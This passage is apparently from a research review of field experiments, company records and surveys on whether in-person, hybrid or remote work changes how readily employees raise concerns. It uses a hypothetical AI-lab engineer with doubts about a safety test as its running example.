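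Familiarity could reduce the persuasive advantage of meeting in person, because colleagues have already had a chance to learn whom to trust. It could also reduce how much franker people are in writing, if those who know each other well are frank anyway. Kiesler and colleagues found similar results for friends and strangers, which counts against this effect on frankness, but their friends were discussing imaginary dilemmas. If Edmondson is right that psychological safety can't form among strangers in a laboratory, these experiments may have tested embarrassment and politeness and missed most of what unplanned contact is supposed to build over months.

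Higher stakes could also reverse the finding that people are more candid in writing. A student who emailed blunt remarks about a résumé had nothing to fear from a written record, but an engineer who warns about a launch in writing may have something to fear. She might be franker in writing than in person about a formatting error, but more guarded in writing about a dangerous error. Testing this would require participants who could lose something by speaking up, which is difficult to arrange ethically.

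### A virtual water cooler

Field experiments inside companies avoid part of this problem, because the participants have real jobs and bosses. In the summer of 2020, Iavor Bojinov, Prithwiraj Choudhury and Jacqueline Lane worked with a large global company that had moved its internship online, and randomly assigned all 1,370 North American interns to one of five groups. The World Bank's *Onboarding summer interns in a virtual work environment*, by the economist David McKenzie, describes the first draft of their study.

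Two groups had "virtual water coolers", half-hour weekly video chats with three or four other interns. In one group of 219 interns, a senior manager also joined the chats. This manager wasn't their supervisor and had no say in whether they got a job. The other group, of 218 interns, had no manager on the calls. A third group could send written questions to senior managers, a fourth did a small project together, and the remaining 518 interns got nothing extra.

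Interns who met a senior manager were 7.3 percentage points more likely to get a job offer than those who did the group project, and 4.7 points more likely than those who could send written questions. They were only 2 points more likely to get one than interns who got nothing extra, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the 7.3-point gap therefore arose because the group-project interns did about 5 points worse than those who got nothing extra, and the project may have hurt their chances. Over 91% of all interns received an offer, which left little room for improvement. McKenzie noted that the researchers had made many comparisons without adjusting for the number of them, and that they couldn't statistically distinguish the effects of chats with a manager from those of chats without one.

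The later version, *Virtual water coolers* (Choudhury, Lane and Bojinov, 2023), makes the narrower claim that sessions with a senior manager may help when the manager and the interns match demographically or when the sessions happen at regular intervals. It also reports that the sessions took up interns' time. If the benefit depends on a demographic match, sessions at a lab whose senior staff are mostly men could mostly help male newcomers.

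The study measured job offers and performance ratings, neither of which is on the ladder. Nobody recorded what people said in the chats. The closest measure to speaking up came from a survey, where interns with a closer demographic match to their manager reported finding it easier to ask others for help, which resembles asking a naive question. The design is still interesting for an AI lab because it puts a new hire in touch with someone senior who doesn't write her evaluation. But these conversations were scheduled and on video, so any benefit would show that informal contact can be arranged without an office. The weak results also give little reason to expect much from half an hour a week.

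### A randomised trial of hybrid work

The experiment closest to the working week at an AI lab took place at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports on a six-month trial with 1,612 engineers and marketing and finance staff. Staff with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in on all five days. Liang is the company's co-founder and chairman.

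Over the six months, 4.8% of the hybrid group quit, compared with 7.2% of the office group. Performance grades over the next two years were practically the same, and the researchers could rule out an average effect as large as half a letter grade. The lower quit rate is relevant to speaking up because, on Hirschman's argument, a strict office rule could lead some of a lab's critics to quit. But the trial didn't identify the critics, so it can't show whether hybrid work made them more likely to stay.

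It also had no measure of voice. The closest data came from the text of performance reviews, which the researchers sorted by keywords into nine categories. "Communication" included collaboration, suggestions and sharing, while "risk" covered compliance, safety, monitoring and privacy. Scores in these categories didn't differ detectably between the groups. But a good "risk" score means that a manager approved of how somebody handled risk-related work, so an employee could score well after keeping quiet about a serious fault, or score worse after annoying the manager by raising it.

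The trial might have found little effect on voice even with a perfect measure of it. Staff in the hybrid group stayed home on fewer than half the days they could, or about one day a week. They had also worked at the company for 6.4 years on average, and Trip.com left interns and new staff on probation out of the trial because it thought they needed to learn on site. Office contact might matter most for newcomers like the engineer. Bloom and colleagues weren't sure that their results would apply to people who come in one day a week or less, which is close to Anthropic's minimum.

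The experiment also measured the effect of contact less cleanly than the effect of being allowed to stay home. Staff with odd and even birthdays worked in the same teams, so when half a team stayed home on Friday, the other half had fewer colleagues in the office. If colleagues' absence made people less willing to speak up, both groups would have spoken up less, and the difference between them would have understated the effect. The researchers found no such spillover in performance reviews or promotions, but they had no way to check whether it affected warnings.

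An earlier version of the study, *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2022), found that the hybrid group sent 12.7% more messages on the company's internal system. The increase was 19.3% on Fridays, when many were at home, but still 10.7% on Tuesdays, when they were in the office. Staff said they had become more likely to ask a simple question about code or a customer by message, even when they could have asked in person. They also used Zoom to meet colleagues on other floors.

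So hybrid work may change office days as well as home days. Unplanned contact should make naive questions the easiest to raise, and at Trip.com some of those questions moved into chat. If the same happens at an AI lab, the engineer might message a colleague two desks away about the filter, and nobody nearby would overhear and correct her. That would also make a hybrid worker's office days look less useful than they would be if everybody came in all week. The messages show only that people communicated more in writing. They may also have spoken less in person, but nobody counted those conversations.

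The hybrid group sent 20% more messages to close contacts and 6.3% more to everyone else. This could leave a newcomer out, particularly if the person who understands her problem works on another team. However, teams at Trip.com coordinated their home days without being told to. An employee whose whole team was at home on a given day was 55 percentage points more likely to stay home than one whose whole team was in. Colleagues may therefore overlap in the office much more than they would if everyone picked days independently.

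Choudhury, Espinosa and colleagues (2026) presented results on how being in the office together changes what colleagues write to each other, separating messages between peers from messages between managers and staff. Being in together replaced some messages between peers about coordinating work, but was associated with more messages between managers and staff about monitoring. For the engineer, that might mean more contact with her manager on days when both are in, although a manager who asks for a progress report may not want to hear about a faulty test. The researchers acknowledged that their data missed WhatsApp messages and conversations in person or by phone, among other things, so a warning given aloud at someone's desk wouldn't have appeared.

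## Company records of who talks to whom and who reports misconduct

Door badges, chat servers and code-review systems record what people do at work. These records are a useful check on experiments with strangers and on surveys in which people may misremember how often they talk to colleagues. Companies and regulators also count reports of misconduct. If unplanned contact helps people raise concerns, both kinds of record might have changed when offices closed in 2020 and later reopened.

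### Engineers who sat near their teammates

The most detailed records come from a Fortune 500 online retailer. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023; last revised June 2026) follows the retailer's software engineers from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues must review an engineer's code changes before they go live, and usually one reviewer comes from the engineer's own team and one from outside it. Reviewers point out problems and suggest improvements, so a review comment is a small, written example of criticising a colleague's work. A total of 1,055 engineers received 174,014 of these comments between August 2019 and December 2020.

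Before the pandemic, some teams of engineers sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. Which arrangement a team had often depended on whether a desk near the others was free when someone joined. When the offices closed, everyone worked apart. Any difference between the two kinds of team that was caused by sitting together should then have shrunk, while a difference caused by something else, such as harder projects, should have stayed.

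While the offices were open, engineers on teams in one building received 1.92 more comments on each program (one set of changes to the code) than engineers on teams split across two buildings. After the offices closed, the gap shrank to 0.57. The drop of 1.35 comments is a difference-in-differences estimate of how much sitting together had added. When the researchers accounted for stable differences between engineers, the estimate rose to 1.47 comments, or 18.3%. Comments from people on other teams showed no such change, which counts against the projects being the cause.

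At this company, people who saw each other also wrote each other more criticism. Engineers on teams in one building also asked 48.4% more follow-up questions during reviews, though this was only about one extra question for every eight programs. The difference disappeared when the offices closed. These questions are close to the top of the ladder of acts, and many went to someone more senior, since the reviewer had been at the company longer than the code's author in 70% of reviews.

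For the same reason, the comments themselves are weak evidence about warnings. Most of the criticism went from senior people to junior ones. The reviewers had also been asked for their opinion, and managers expected them to give it. The engineer who doubts the filter would be criticising a longer-serving colleague's work, which nobody asked her to review.

The lost comments included substantive feedback. Emanuel and colleagues hired outside engineers to rate a sample of comments and trained a program to predict those ratings for the rest. Losing proximity led to 21% to 23% fewer comments that the program rated as helpful, well reasoned, actionable or likely to change the code, a larger drop than for comments overall. But giving a helpful comment on how a function handles errors is very different from telling a colleague that a release should be delayed.

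### Who gained and who paid

Engineers who were new to the company or under 29 gained the most comments from sitting near their team. The researchers found no detectable effect for engineers who were neither. Women gained more than men. When the offices closed, women who had sat with their whole team lost 3.71 more comments per program than women on teams split between two buildings. For men, the difference was 1.01. Women also received feedback from 14.7% fewer people per program after losing proximity, while the number hardly changed for men. The researchers think women became more reluctant to ask for feedback remotely.

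Sitting with their teams took up senior engineers' time. While the offices were open, senior engineers who did so wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those whose teams were split between two buildings. The gap disappeared when the offices closed. One senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut" because she had felt more productive at home and had worried that she was mentoring less. At an AI lab a few days before a launch, the people best able to judge a doubt about a test may have the least time to hear it.

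Engineers also lost the benefit of proximity easily. Those a ten-minute walk from their teammates received no more feedback than those whose teammates were spread across the country. Most teams had a norm of "one Zoom, all Zoom", so a single absent person moved the whole meeting online. Even two people in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if one of their teammates was in another building. By that reasoning, the engineer's office days would help her less whenever the test's author is at home, even in her conversations with everyone else.

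The company later called its staff back, but badge data show that they came in less often than it asked. Engineers averaged 0.6 office days a week when it encouraged two, and 1.9 when it asked for three. Under the three-day request, an engineer whose team all belonged to the same office was there with about 27% of her teammates on an average weekday. She therefore overlapped with any one of them a little over 1.3 days a week, compared with the 1.8 expected if everyone came in on three randomly chosen days. Most people at the retailer came in between Tuesday and Thursday, which increased the overlap.

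Data from that later period also hint at how much office time is enough. When attendance was 1.9 days a week, engineers whose teams shared an office were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those with distant teammates, against an average rate of 3.5%. The gap was significantly smaller when attendance was 0.6 days a week. Anthropic's minimum of 25%, or 1.25 days a week, falls between the two levels, so these results don't show whether it is enough. Engineers could also introduce fewer bugs because their skills improved, without becoming more candid.

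Some of the benefit lasted, since engineers who had sat with their teams before the closure wrote better code than others once everybody was at home. They were also more likely to leave for a better job during the closure (1.2% a month against 0.9%), which the researchers read as a sign that they had learned more. This counts slightly against the hope that office friendships will keep worried staff at a lab long enough to speak up. But these engineers had stopped meeting in person by then, so their departures don't show how such friendships affect people who still see each other.

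### Contact between groups at Microsoft

The effect at the retailer was confined to teammates, but a safety concern often has to reach people outside the team. The engineer may need someone on the product team who knows whether the filter will ship, a biologist who can say how much it matters, and a manager with the authority to delay the release. Network researchers use the term "weak ties" for people one deals with only occasionally, who are more likely to know things that one's own team doesn't.

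Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied what happened to these ties when Microsoft sent its staff home in 2020. Their paper, *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, was part of Microsoft's own research programme on the future of work. The data covered emails, calendars, instant messages and calls for 61,182 US employees from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Holtz's (2021) summary, *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration*. Some staff had worked from home before the pandemic, so any change in their behaviour had to come from something else, such as closed schools or general stress. The researchers subtracted that change from the change among staff newly sent home, and treated the remainder as the effect of remote work.

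*The Future of Information Work*, an article about the same research, gives the main estimates. A "bridging tie" here is a connection between working groups, identified from how people collaborate, regardless of the organisation chart.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of other business groups a person had contact with | Down 7% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with those groups | Down 26% |
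| Number of bridging ties | Down 9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on bridging ties | Down 41% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with weak ties | Down 32% |

These are percentages of the earlier level. If the engineer had spent 5 of her 20 hours of weekly collaboration with other groups, a 26% fall would leave her with 3.7 hours. She would still know nearly as many groups but would talk to them less. Less contact matters most when two people in different groups each understand only part of a problem.

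Meanwhile, the groups became more connected internally. Holtz cites earlier research that found people with strong ties trust each other more and try harder to make sure the other person understands. Working from home could therefore help the engineer check her doubt with a close teammate, but make her less likely to hear from the product team that the filter won't ship.

The large falls in the table may exaggerate the change. All the data came from electronic systems, which don't record chats between neighbours in an office. When everyone works from home, those chats become messages and calls, which add to the recorded time within the team. The recorded share of time with other groups would then fall even if people talked to them as much as before. This problem has less effect on the number of groups and the number of bridging ties, which fell by less than 10%.

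Yang and colleagues found that remote work increased the hours people spent on unscheduled calls, even though it reduced total meeting and call hours by 5%. Jessica Methot, a management scholar who interviewed people after the pandemic began, is more pessimistic about unplanned contact. In *How Remote Work Changes Employee Interactions* (Butcher, 2025), she says, "You're not bumping into someone on Zoom". Both can be right, because someone still has to decide to make an unscheduled call.

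The study also excluded senior leaders and teams that routinely handle particularly sensitive data. These omissions matter here because a serious warning usually has to reach someone senior, and a team that tests models for dangerous biology might well count as sensitive. Everyone in the study was working from home full time during an unusual few months, and hybrid staff might keep more of their ties. But many of the effects came as much from having remote colleagues as from working remotely oneself, so if the engineer came in while colleagues stayed home, that would probably restore only part of what the engineer had lost.

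### When people sit closer and talk less

Putting people in the same room doesn't guarantee conversation. Bernstein and Turban (2018), in *The impact of the ‘open’ workspace on human collaboration*, studied two Fortune 500 headquarters that replaced cubicles with open-plan offices to encourage face-to-face contact. Employees wore badges with infrared sensors that detected whom they were facing and microphones that detected whether they were talking, but not what they said.

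At the first company, 52 people wore the badges for three weeks before the move and three weeks after it. Their face-to-face time fell by 72%, from about 5.8 hours a day to 1.7. They sent each other 56% more emails and 67% more instant messages. At the second company, the researchers followed 100 people for eight weeks before and after the move. Face-to-face time fell by roughly 70%, and email rose by 22% to 50%, depending on the calculation. Of the 1,830 pairs of colleagues who had any contact, 643 talked less in person after the move and 141 talked more.

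Neither company kept a comparable group in cubicles, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused part of the fall. The badges recorded 5.8 hours of conversation a day, which is a lot for office workers and suggests that they overcounted. But the researchers got similar results with stricter definitions, and such similar falls at two companies are hard to explain by chance.

Bernstein and Turban think people were protecting their privacy. An employee who doesn't want an audience can see that a colleague is at her desk and email her instead. This might be a minor nuisance for code feedback, but an open floor may discourage the conversation about safety that the engineer needs to have.

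This seems to be the opposite of the retailer's result, where engineers who sat together also wrote more to each other. But the retailer's office was open-plan, so its engineers had no walls between them whether they sat near their teammates or a walk away. Bernstein and Turban's staff stayed about as near each other as before but lost their walls. Being near people could increase contact while being visible to others reduces it. If so, a lab would do better to seat a team together and give it somewhere private to talk than to remove partitions and wait for chance meetings.

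At the second company, changes in who talked to whom in person didn't predict changes in who emailed whom. Studies that measure contact through emails could therefore miss changes in face-to-face contact. Microsoft's records, for example, could be accurate about messages and calls but still be a poor measure of who talked to whom in person.

### Tips to a financial regulator

Counts of misconduct reports measure a later step in speaking up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, accepts tips from anyone. A whistleblower whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The figures up to 2022 come from Arnold & Porter's *5 Takeaways From SEC Annual Whistleblower Report* (2022), a commentary by a commercial law firm. The later figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*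 (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

| Year to 30 September | Tips received | Tips from the same two people | Tips from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,212 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2020 | 6,911 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2021 | 12,210 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2022 | 12,322 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
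| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

Tips to the SEC rose by 77% in the first full fiscal year of the pandemic. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests that remote work may have made it easier to collect evidence, for example by taking screenshots, and to report it. If so, working from home helped with one of the riskiest forms of speaking up, because colleagues couldn't see what the whistleblower was doing. That wouldn't contradict the idea that an office helps people ask small questions, such as checking a setting with a colleague at the next desk.

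The later numbers don't match the return of staff to offices very well. Without the two prolific tipsters, the total stayed close to 11,000 in 2023 and 2024, then rose by about a third in 2025. Those two people account for most of the increase in the headline total, which more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

Many tipsters don't work for the company they report. Investors, competitors and people who watch the market can all file. About 38% of the whistleblowers who received awards in 2024 were outsiders, though the share among all tips could be quite different. In 2025, the most common allegations were market manipulation, at 28%, and fraud in selling investments, at 27%. A member of the public can suspect either without working at the company.

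The SEC's published breakdowns of tips don't separate people who work at home from people who work in offices. The appendices to the *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2022), from the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower, sort tips by type of allegation and by state or country of origin, and the 2024 and 2025 reports use similar categories. The jump in tips in 2021 therefore can't show whether people at home were more likely to report than people in offices. The SEC's remit is also far from AI safety, since a doubt about a biology test would concern it only if the doubt related to a breach of securities law, such as misleading investors.

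### Why a rise in reports is hard to read

Even if all the tips had come from employees and the SEC knew where each of them worked, the total would still be ambiguous. The number of formal reports depends on how many problems people notice, how many of those they settle informally, and how many of the rest they report. In the invented figures below, formal reports double from 10 to 20 in three cases, each for a different reason.

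| Situation | Problems noticed | Settled informally | Formally reported | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| More wrongdoing | 200 | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| Staff more willing to report | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Fewer problems settled informally | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Only the third row is good news. In the last row, people at home can no longer sort things out in a quick conversation. Some use the formal channel instead, but more say nothing, and a manager who looks only at the reports would conclude that staff had become braver. Similarly, if hotline reports dropped off after a lab brought everyone back to the office, people might be settling their concerns in person, or they might have become afraid to use the hotline.

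A formal report can also follow repeated attempts to raise a concern internally. In 2024, one whistleblower received more than $37 million after their persistent internal reports had led the employer to investigate and report itself to the SEC. The agency can increase awards for whistleblowers who used internal channels. A count of tips can therefore include people who spoke up repeatedly at work, and it leaves out people whose employers responded to their first report.

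A company's hotline would be a better source than a regulator because its reports come mainly from staff. To compare office and home, the company would need to record where each person was working when they noticed the problem and when they reported it, and how many staff worked in each place. It would also need an estimate of unreported problems, which no hotline can provide.

### Contact without content

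The measurements of contact are much better than the tip counts. They cover thousands of people, and researchers at the retailer and at Microsoft had comparison groups. But the measurements mostly leave out what people told each other. By design, Bernstein and Turban's badges did not record it. The Microsoft estimates cover only who communicated, for how long and by what means, so a half-hour call about a birthday counts the same as a half-hour call about a faulty test.

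More contact doesn't automatically give staff better access to help, according to *Governing relational opportunity in hybrid work*, a 2026 review. It cites research in which remote and hybrid staff knew who had the knowledge they needed but lacked the confidence to approach that person. A contact list could show an engineer as one step away from a biologist even if she had never dared to write to him. The review also found that companies' formal efforts to encourage informal contact didn't automatically bring back useful conversations.

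Some company research looks at what employees contribute as well as whom they contact. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*, which is about new ideas, argues that working from home makes random encounters nearly impossible but also gives people quiet time that might improve their ideas. The argument is plausible for ideas, but an employee with a safety concern could use that quiet time to talk herself out of raising it.

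Emanuel and colleagues came closest to linking contact between coworkers with what they said, since they had the text of every review comment. They also knew which later programs had faults serious enough that someone reversed them immediately. If both sets of records covered the same programs, a researcher could test whether reviewers who sat near the author were more likely to flag a fault before the program went live. But the comments end in December 2020, the month the fault records begin, so the researchers couldn't trace a fault back to a reviewer who had noticed it or kept quiet.

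## Surveys and diaries comparing office and remote workers

Company records don't show when a reviewer notices a fault and keeps quiet, so researchers studying silence mostly have to ask people. They can compare the same person's office days with their remote days (a within-person comparison) or people who work remotely a lot with people who seldom do (a between-person comparison). One small diary study made both comparisons with the same fifty people, and the two gave opposite results.

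### Ten days of diaries in New Zealand

Chernoglazova's master's dissertation, *Flexible Work During COVID-19* (2022), measured psychological safety and voice daily. Its 50 participants were full-time office workers who could do some of their work elsewhere, and half worked in government. At 4:30 each afternoon for ten working days, they received a short survey about that day, which expired at midnight. They used a seven-point scale to rate three statements on psychological safety, including "It was difficult to ask others on my team for help", and three on voice, including "I spoke up in my team with ideas or suggestions".

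Chernoglazova compared 160 office days with 244 remote days, leaving out 45 days on which people worked in both places. The three counts add up to 449, but the dissertation reports 439 completed surveys. The table shows how much lower people scored on remote days.

| What participants rated | Remote days minus office days | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | -0.18 | -0.35 to 0.00 | .053 |
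| Voice | -0.17 | -0.34 to 0.01 | .058 |
| Belonging | -0.21 | -0.37 to -0.05 | .010 |
| Inclusion | -0.11 | -0.25 to 0.04 | .140 |

These gaps are small. A person would produce a gap of 0.17 by lowering one of the three voice ratings by one point on every second remote day. Average scores were close to 6 out of 7 throughout.

The results for psychological safety and voice both narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance, a p-value below 5%. The p-value for psychological safety was about 5.3%, meaning that if location made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5.3% of the time. Chernoglazova accepted p-values below 10% and counted both predictions as supported. Chernoglazova mentions this looser standard in the discussion but not in the abstract, which reports that psychological safety and voice were lower on remote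 days.

There is a reasonable case for that decision. A p-value of 5.3% is hardly weaker evidence than one of 4.9%. Chernoglazova had also predicted the direction of both gaps, and a test that counted only gaps in that direction would have roughly halved the p-values. But the dissertation covers four outcomes, and the more outcomes a researcher tests, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. Only the gap in belonging would remain significant after a strict correction for this. Belonging is the diary's firmest result, but it matters less here than voice because, as Edmondson warned, people in close-knit teams can become less willing to disagree. The true gap in voice could be twice as large as the estimate, or close to zero.

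The study probably understated any real gap. Participants could answer "did not experience today", and Chernoglazova treated those answers as missing. At least 66 of the 439 completed surveys, about 15%, have no voice score. If someone had a doubt at home but no conversation in which to raise it, that day could be left out of the comparison. Quieter people also completed fewer surveys. Each extra point on the initial voice questionnaire roughly doubled a participant's odds of completing a given day's survey.

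The diaries ran from September to November 2021, when an unexpected lockdown kept many participants in Auckland, Northland and Waikato at home. Participants with no office days can't contribute to a comparison of office and remote days, so the sample for that comparison is smaller than 50. Some of those who could commute went in to see their colleagues and found the office empty. Those days still count as office days, even though they offered no chance of unplanned contact.

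Team meetings could also have exaggerated the gap, because people may go in on the days when their team meets, and a meeting gives them more chances to speak wherever it takes place. Comparing each person's responses across days controls for personality and seniority, but not for differences between the days themselves. Chernoglazova asked how participants had communicated each day, but the main analysis compares only locations, so it can't separate chance conversations from scheduled ones.

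### Why people who stay home more can feel safer

The between-person results looked quite different. Participants who usually worked remotely more often had higher psychological safety, by 0.12 points for each extra remote day a week (p = .017). They did not report less voice, and the estimate was 0.09 points higher per day, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .140).

An invented example shows how a person can feel less safe on remote days while those with more remote days feel safer overall.

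| Employee | Safety on office days | Safety on remote days | Remote days a week | Weekly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving analyst | 6.3 | 6.1 | 4 | 6.14 |
| Recent hire | 5.8 | 5.6 | 1 | 5.76 |

Both employees feel 0.2 points safer in the office. The analyst, whose secure position gives more freedom to stay home, still has the higher average. A manager who looked only at the averages might conclude that remote work makes people feel safe and send the recent hire home four days a week, which would lower her average to 5.64.

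Something like this may have happened in the diary study. Older participants tended to work remotely more and to feel safer, and Chernoglazova adjusted for how long people had been at their organisation but not for their age. The lockdown also forced many people to work remotely more than they normally would, and the number of remote days they worked during the study didn't predict how safe they felt. If remote work itself made people feel safe, the forced days should have done so too, although ten days may be too short to notice an effect.

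Chernoglazova suggests that people who feel safe may choose to work remotely more, or that frequent remote workers may have become comfortable talking online. They may also put more effort into keeping in touch. According to a summary of research published by the Journal of Management Studies, the fear of disconnection is making office relationships stronger. If so, people who are rarely in the office would make up for some of the contact they lose.

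Workers could also produce both patterns by saving questions for office days. Suppose the engineer who doubts the filter thinks of a question at home on Monday and asks it in the office on Tuesday. Her diary would show her speaking up less on the remote day, but over the week she would have asked as many questions as anyone else. The delay does little harm for most questions, but it does matter for a doubt about Thursday's release.

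### Other people who have worked both ways

O'Brien, Ravichandran and Brodke (2024), in *Employee voice behavior and perceived control*, found no dip in voice among municipal employees in the Great Lakes region of the United States who had worked both remotely and in person. They concluded that voice is a stable attitude that the move to remote work didn't change. The doctoral version, *Employee Voice Behavior and Perceived Control*, describes the sample as 81 public utilities department staff who had worked both ways at the peak of the pandemic.

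A finding of no difference among 81 people doesn't easily rule out a gap as small as the one in the New Zealand diaries. The kind of question also matters, because an employee who thinks of herself as outspoken may describe herself that way wherever she works, while a diary records what she did that day. An office at the peak of a pandemic may also have offered few of the casual conversations that are supposed to help employees speak up.

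The municipal staff considered both video staff meetings and one-to-one video calls with their supervisor important, but were satisfied only with the one-to-one calls. These calls are scheduled, and staff are speaking to someone with more power than a colleague at the next desk. If staff can raise an awkward subject on these calls, a lab could get some of the benefit of a private conversation in person without anyone travelling.

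In a 2020 doctoral survey by Bolick, which Chernoglazova summarises, psychological safety didn't change significantly when organisations went remote during the pandemic, but workers reported slightly more difficulty speaking up.

*The hidden costs of hybrid working* (2026), a newer diary study with a larger sample, found results in the same direction as Chernoglazova's daily results. It followed 112 hybrid workers in the United Kingdom. On remote days they helped colleagues less and did less creative work, but performed their core tasks just as well. They also identified less with their team on those days, which statistically accounted for the drop in creative work and, together with lower engagement, for the drop in helping.

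Employees can skip both helping and speaking up without failing at their jobs, so location might affect the two in similar ways, although warnings offend people far more often than help does. The result also bears on the listener, because the engineer is asking for help when she asks the test's author to look at a log. He may be slightly less ready to give it if he is at home.

### Whether the average hides opposite effects

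The diary averages could hide people for whom the office makes speaking up harder. Back, Back and Kriuchkov looked for such differences in *Leveling the Playing Field?*, which surveyed staff at a Finnish university in June 2023. About 30% of staff answered. After dropping fully remote staff and some small groups, the researchers had 832 people, 45% of whom split their time equally between home and campus. Participants rated six statements from Edmondson's scale, and the researchers converted the scores to run from 0 to 10.

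Hybrid and on-site staff hardly differed overall. The estimated effect was 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about a third of a point. The gaps between groups of staff did differ, as the following table shows. A negative number means the group felt less safe than its comparison group.

| Group and comparison | Gap among on-site staff | Gap among hybrid staff | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
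| Non-white staff and white staff | -1.58 | -0.78 | Below .056 |
| Women and men | -0.58 | +0.06 | Below .06 |
| Non-native and native Finnish speakers | -1.17 | -0.58 | Below .09 |
| Staff with and without a sensory disability | -0.01 | -1.51 | Below .037 |

Only the change for sensory disability, a category that included autism, ADHD and dyslexia as well as blindness and deafness, is statistically significant at the 5% level. Back and colleagues also tested physical and mental disabilities and found no clear change. Four of the six tests gave p-values below 10%, which is more than chance would usually produce, though race and native language overlap too much to count as separate evidence. The researchers also conclude that white staff, native speakers and men felt less safe in hybrid work, but chance could explain each of those estimates.

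The pattern fits the idea from the email experiments that text hides status. Women may feel safer at a distance from their colleagues and still get less help from them, so the pattern doesn't necessarily contradict the findings from the online retailer, where women lost the most code feedback when the offices closed.

Differences between jobs are a serious problem for this comparison. Back and colleagues put people who couldn't do their jobs remotely in the on-site group and adjusted only for age. Women in hybrid posts could have different duties and bosses from women who work on site, and those differences might explain the smaller gender gap.

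da Silva-Guimaraes, Fialho and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Autonomy in Defining Work Arrangements*, tried to deal with choice by asking who had decided where people worked. They recruited 506 workers in Brazil, mostly through social media. On Edmondson's seven-point scale, remote staff averaged 5.56, hybrid staff 5.22 and in-person staff 5.00. The advantage of remote staff over each of the other groups was statistically significant only where the employer had chosen the arrangement.

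The result counts somewhat against the explanation that remote staff felt safer simply because confident people choose to stay home. If that were the reason, the difference should have been weakest among staff who had no choice. However, employers had decided for 90% of the sample, and the remaining 49 or so people are too few for a reliable comparison of three arrangements. People also choose their employers, and a company that sends everyone home may differ in other ways from one that insists on the office.

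The researchers suggest that staff take being allowed to work remotely as a sign of trust, and being required to come in as a sign of distrust. Attendance rules can also come with surveillance. According to the Journal of Management Studies, the accounting firm PwC introduced a dashboard in the UK in August 2025 that marks staff amber if they attend less than 60% of the time and red below 40%, and the data are used in performance reviews. A lab that copied this to create more chance meetings might reduce candour overall.

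*The Effect of Telework and Remote Work on Key FEVS Outcomes* (2025), from the US Office of Personnel Management, has the most careful matching of these studies. It uses the 2023 round of the agency's survey of federal employees to compare people who worked in different places but were matched on employer, pay grade, supervisory status, age group, gender, race, disability and length of service. On a five-point index of engagement, fully remote staff averaged 4.1 and fully on-site staff 3.7. Staff who regularly teleworked scored about the same as remote staff.

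Fully remote staff also had 2.4 times the odds of agreeing that management involves employees in decisions affecting their work. If half of on-site staff agreed, about 71% of comparable remote staff would have. This question is fairly close to perceived impact, which Sherf and colleagues linked to speaking up. The other individual questions OPM reports are about cooperation, approaching change, customer service and recognition, and none is about reporting a danger. The matching also sorted occupations into only two broad families, so a laboratory scientist could be matched with a budget analyst.

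### Hidden mistakes and opposite answers

Two commercial questionnaires about mistakes have produced contradictory headlines. The British Psychological Society's *Study explores aspects of psychological safety in different work settings* (2024) describes a survey of 207 office workers, 208 hybrid workers and 258 people who worked entirely from home.

| Tendency | Office | Hybrid | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
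| Sees failure negatively and doesn't admit mistakes | 9% | 29% | 15% |
| Refers questions to leaders unnecessarily | 19% | 34% | 22% |
| Seeks consensus and is less likely to speak up | 9% | 33% | 21% |

The lead author, Amanda Potter, runs the company that publishes the questionnaire. The company benefits when employers believe they have a problem that its product can measure, though this doesn't make the figures wrong. In the second row, taking too many questions to the boss counts as a sign of low psychological safety, but when a biology test may be faulty, asking a manager an unnecessary question does much less harm than failing to ask a necessary one.

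Hybrid workers did worst on all three measures, but they should fall between the other two groups if office contact alone explained the figures. Either different kinds of people work in hybrid jobs, or splitting the week causes its own problems. Potter says that hybrid work succeeds only when it is well organised, for instance when staff come in on the same day and do something social together. In an article for Fortune (2026), researchers similarly describe hybrid staff as constantly switching between home and work modes, and say that people must come in at the same times to meet in person. Some remote workers in their study called their employer's policy "golden handcuffs" because it kept them in jobs they might otherwise leave. Hirschman expected loyalty to make people speak up before quitting, but someone who stays in order to work at home may have a reason to avoid trouble.

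The American survey found the opposite about offices. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reports that the company meQuilibrium surveyed 3,952 US workers in July 2022. Among those who worked on site, 25% felt that mistakes were held against them, compared with 14% of remote and hybrid workers. More on-site workers also found it hard to ask teammates for help (21%, compared with 15%). meQuilibrium sells digital coaching and had itself gone fully remote.

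MeQuilibrium combined remote and hybrid staff, but that can't explain why the two surveys disagree. Combining them in the British figures still gives about 21% who don't admit mistakes, more than twice the 9% among office workers. The surveys also asked different questions. Someone might hide a mistake out of embarrassment even if the team would forgive it, or admit one even if the team would hold it against them. The groups probably differ too, since on-site workers in a broad US sample may include people in shops, hospitals and factories, whose bosses and risks are very unlike those of a software team. Neither survey is good evidence that hybrid engineers at a lab hide more or fewer errors than their colleagues in the office.

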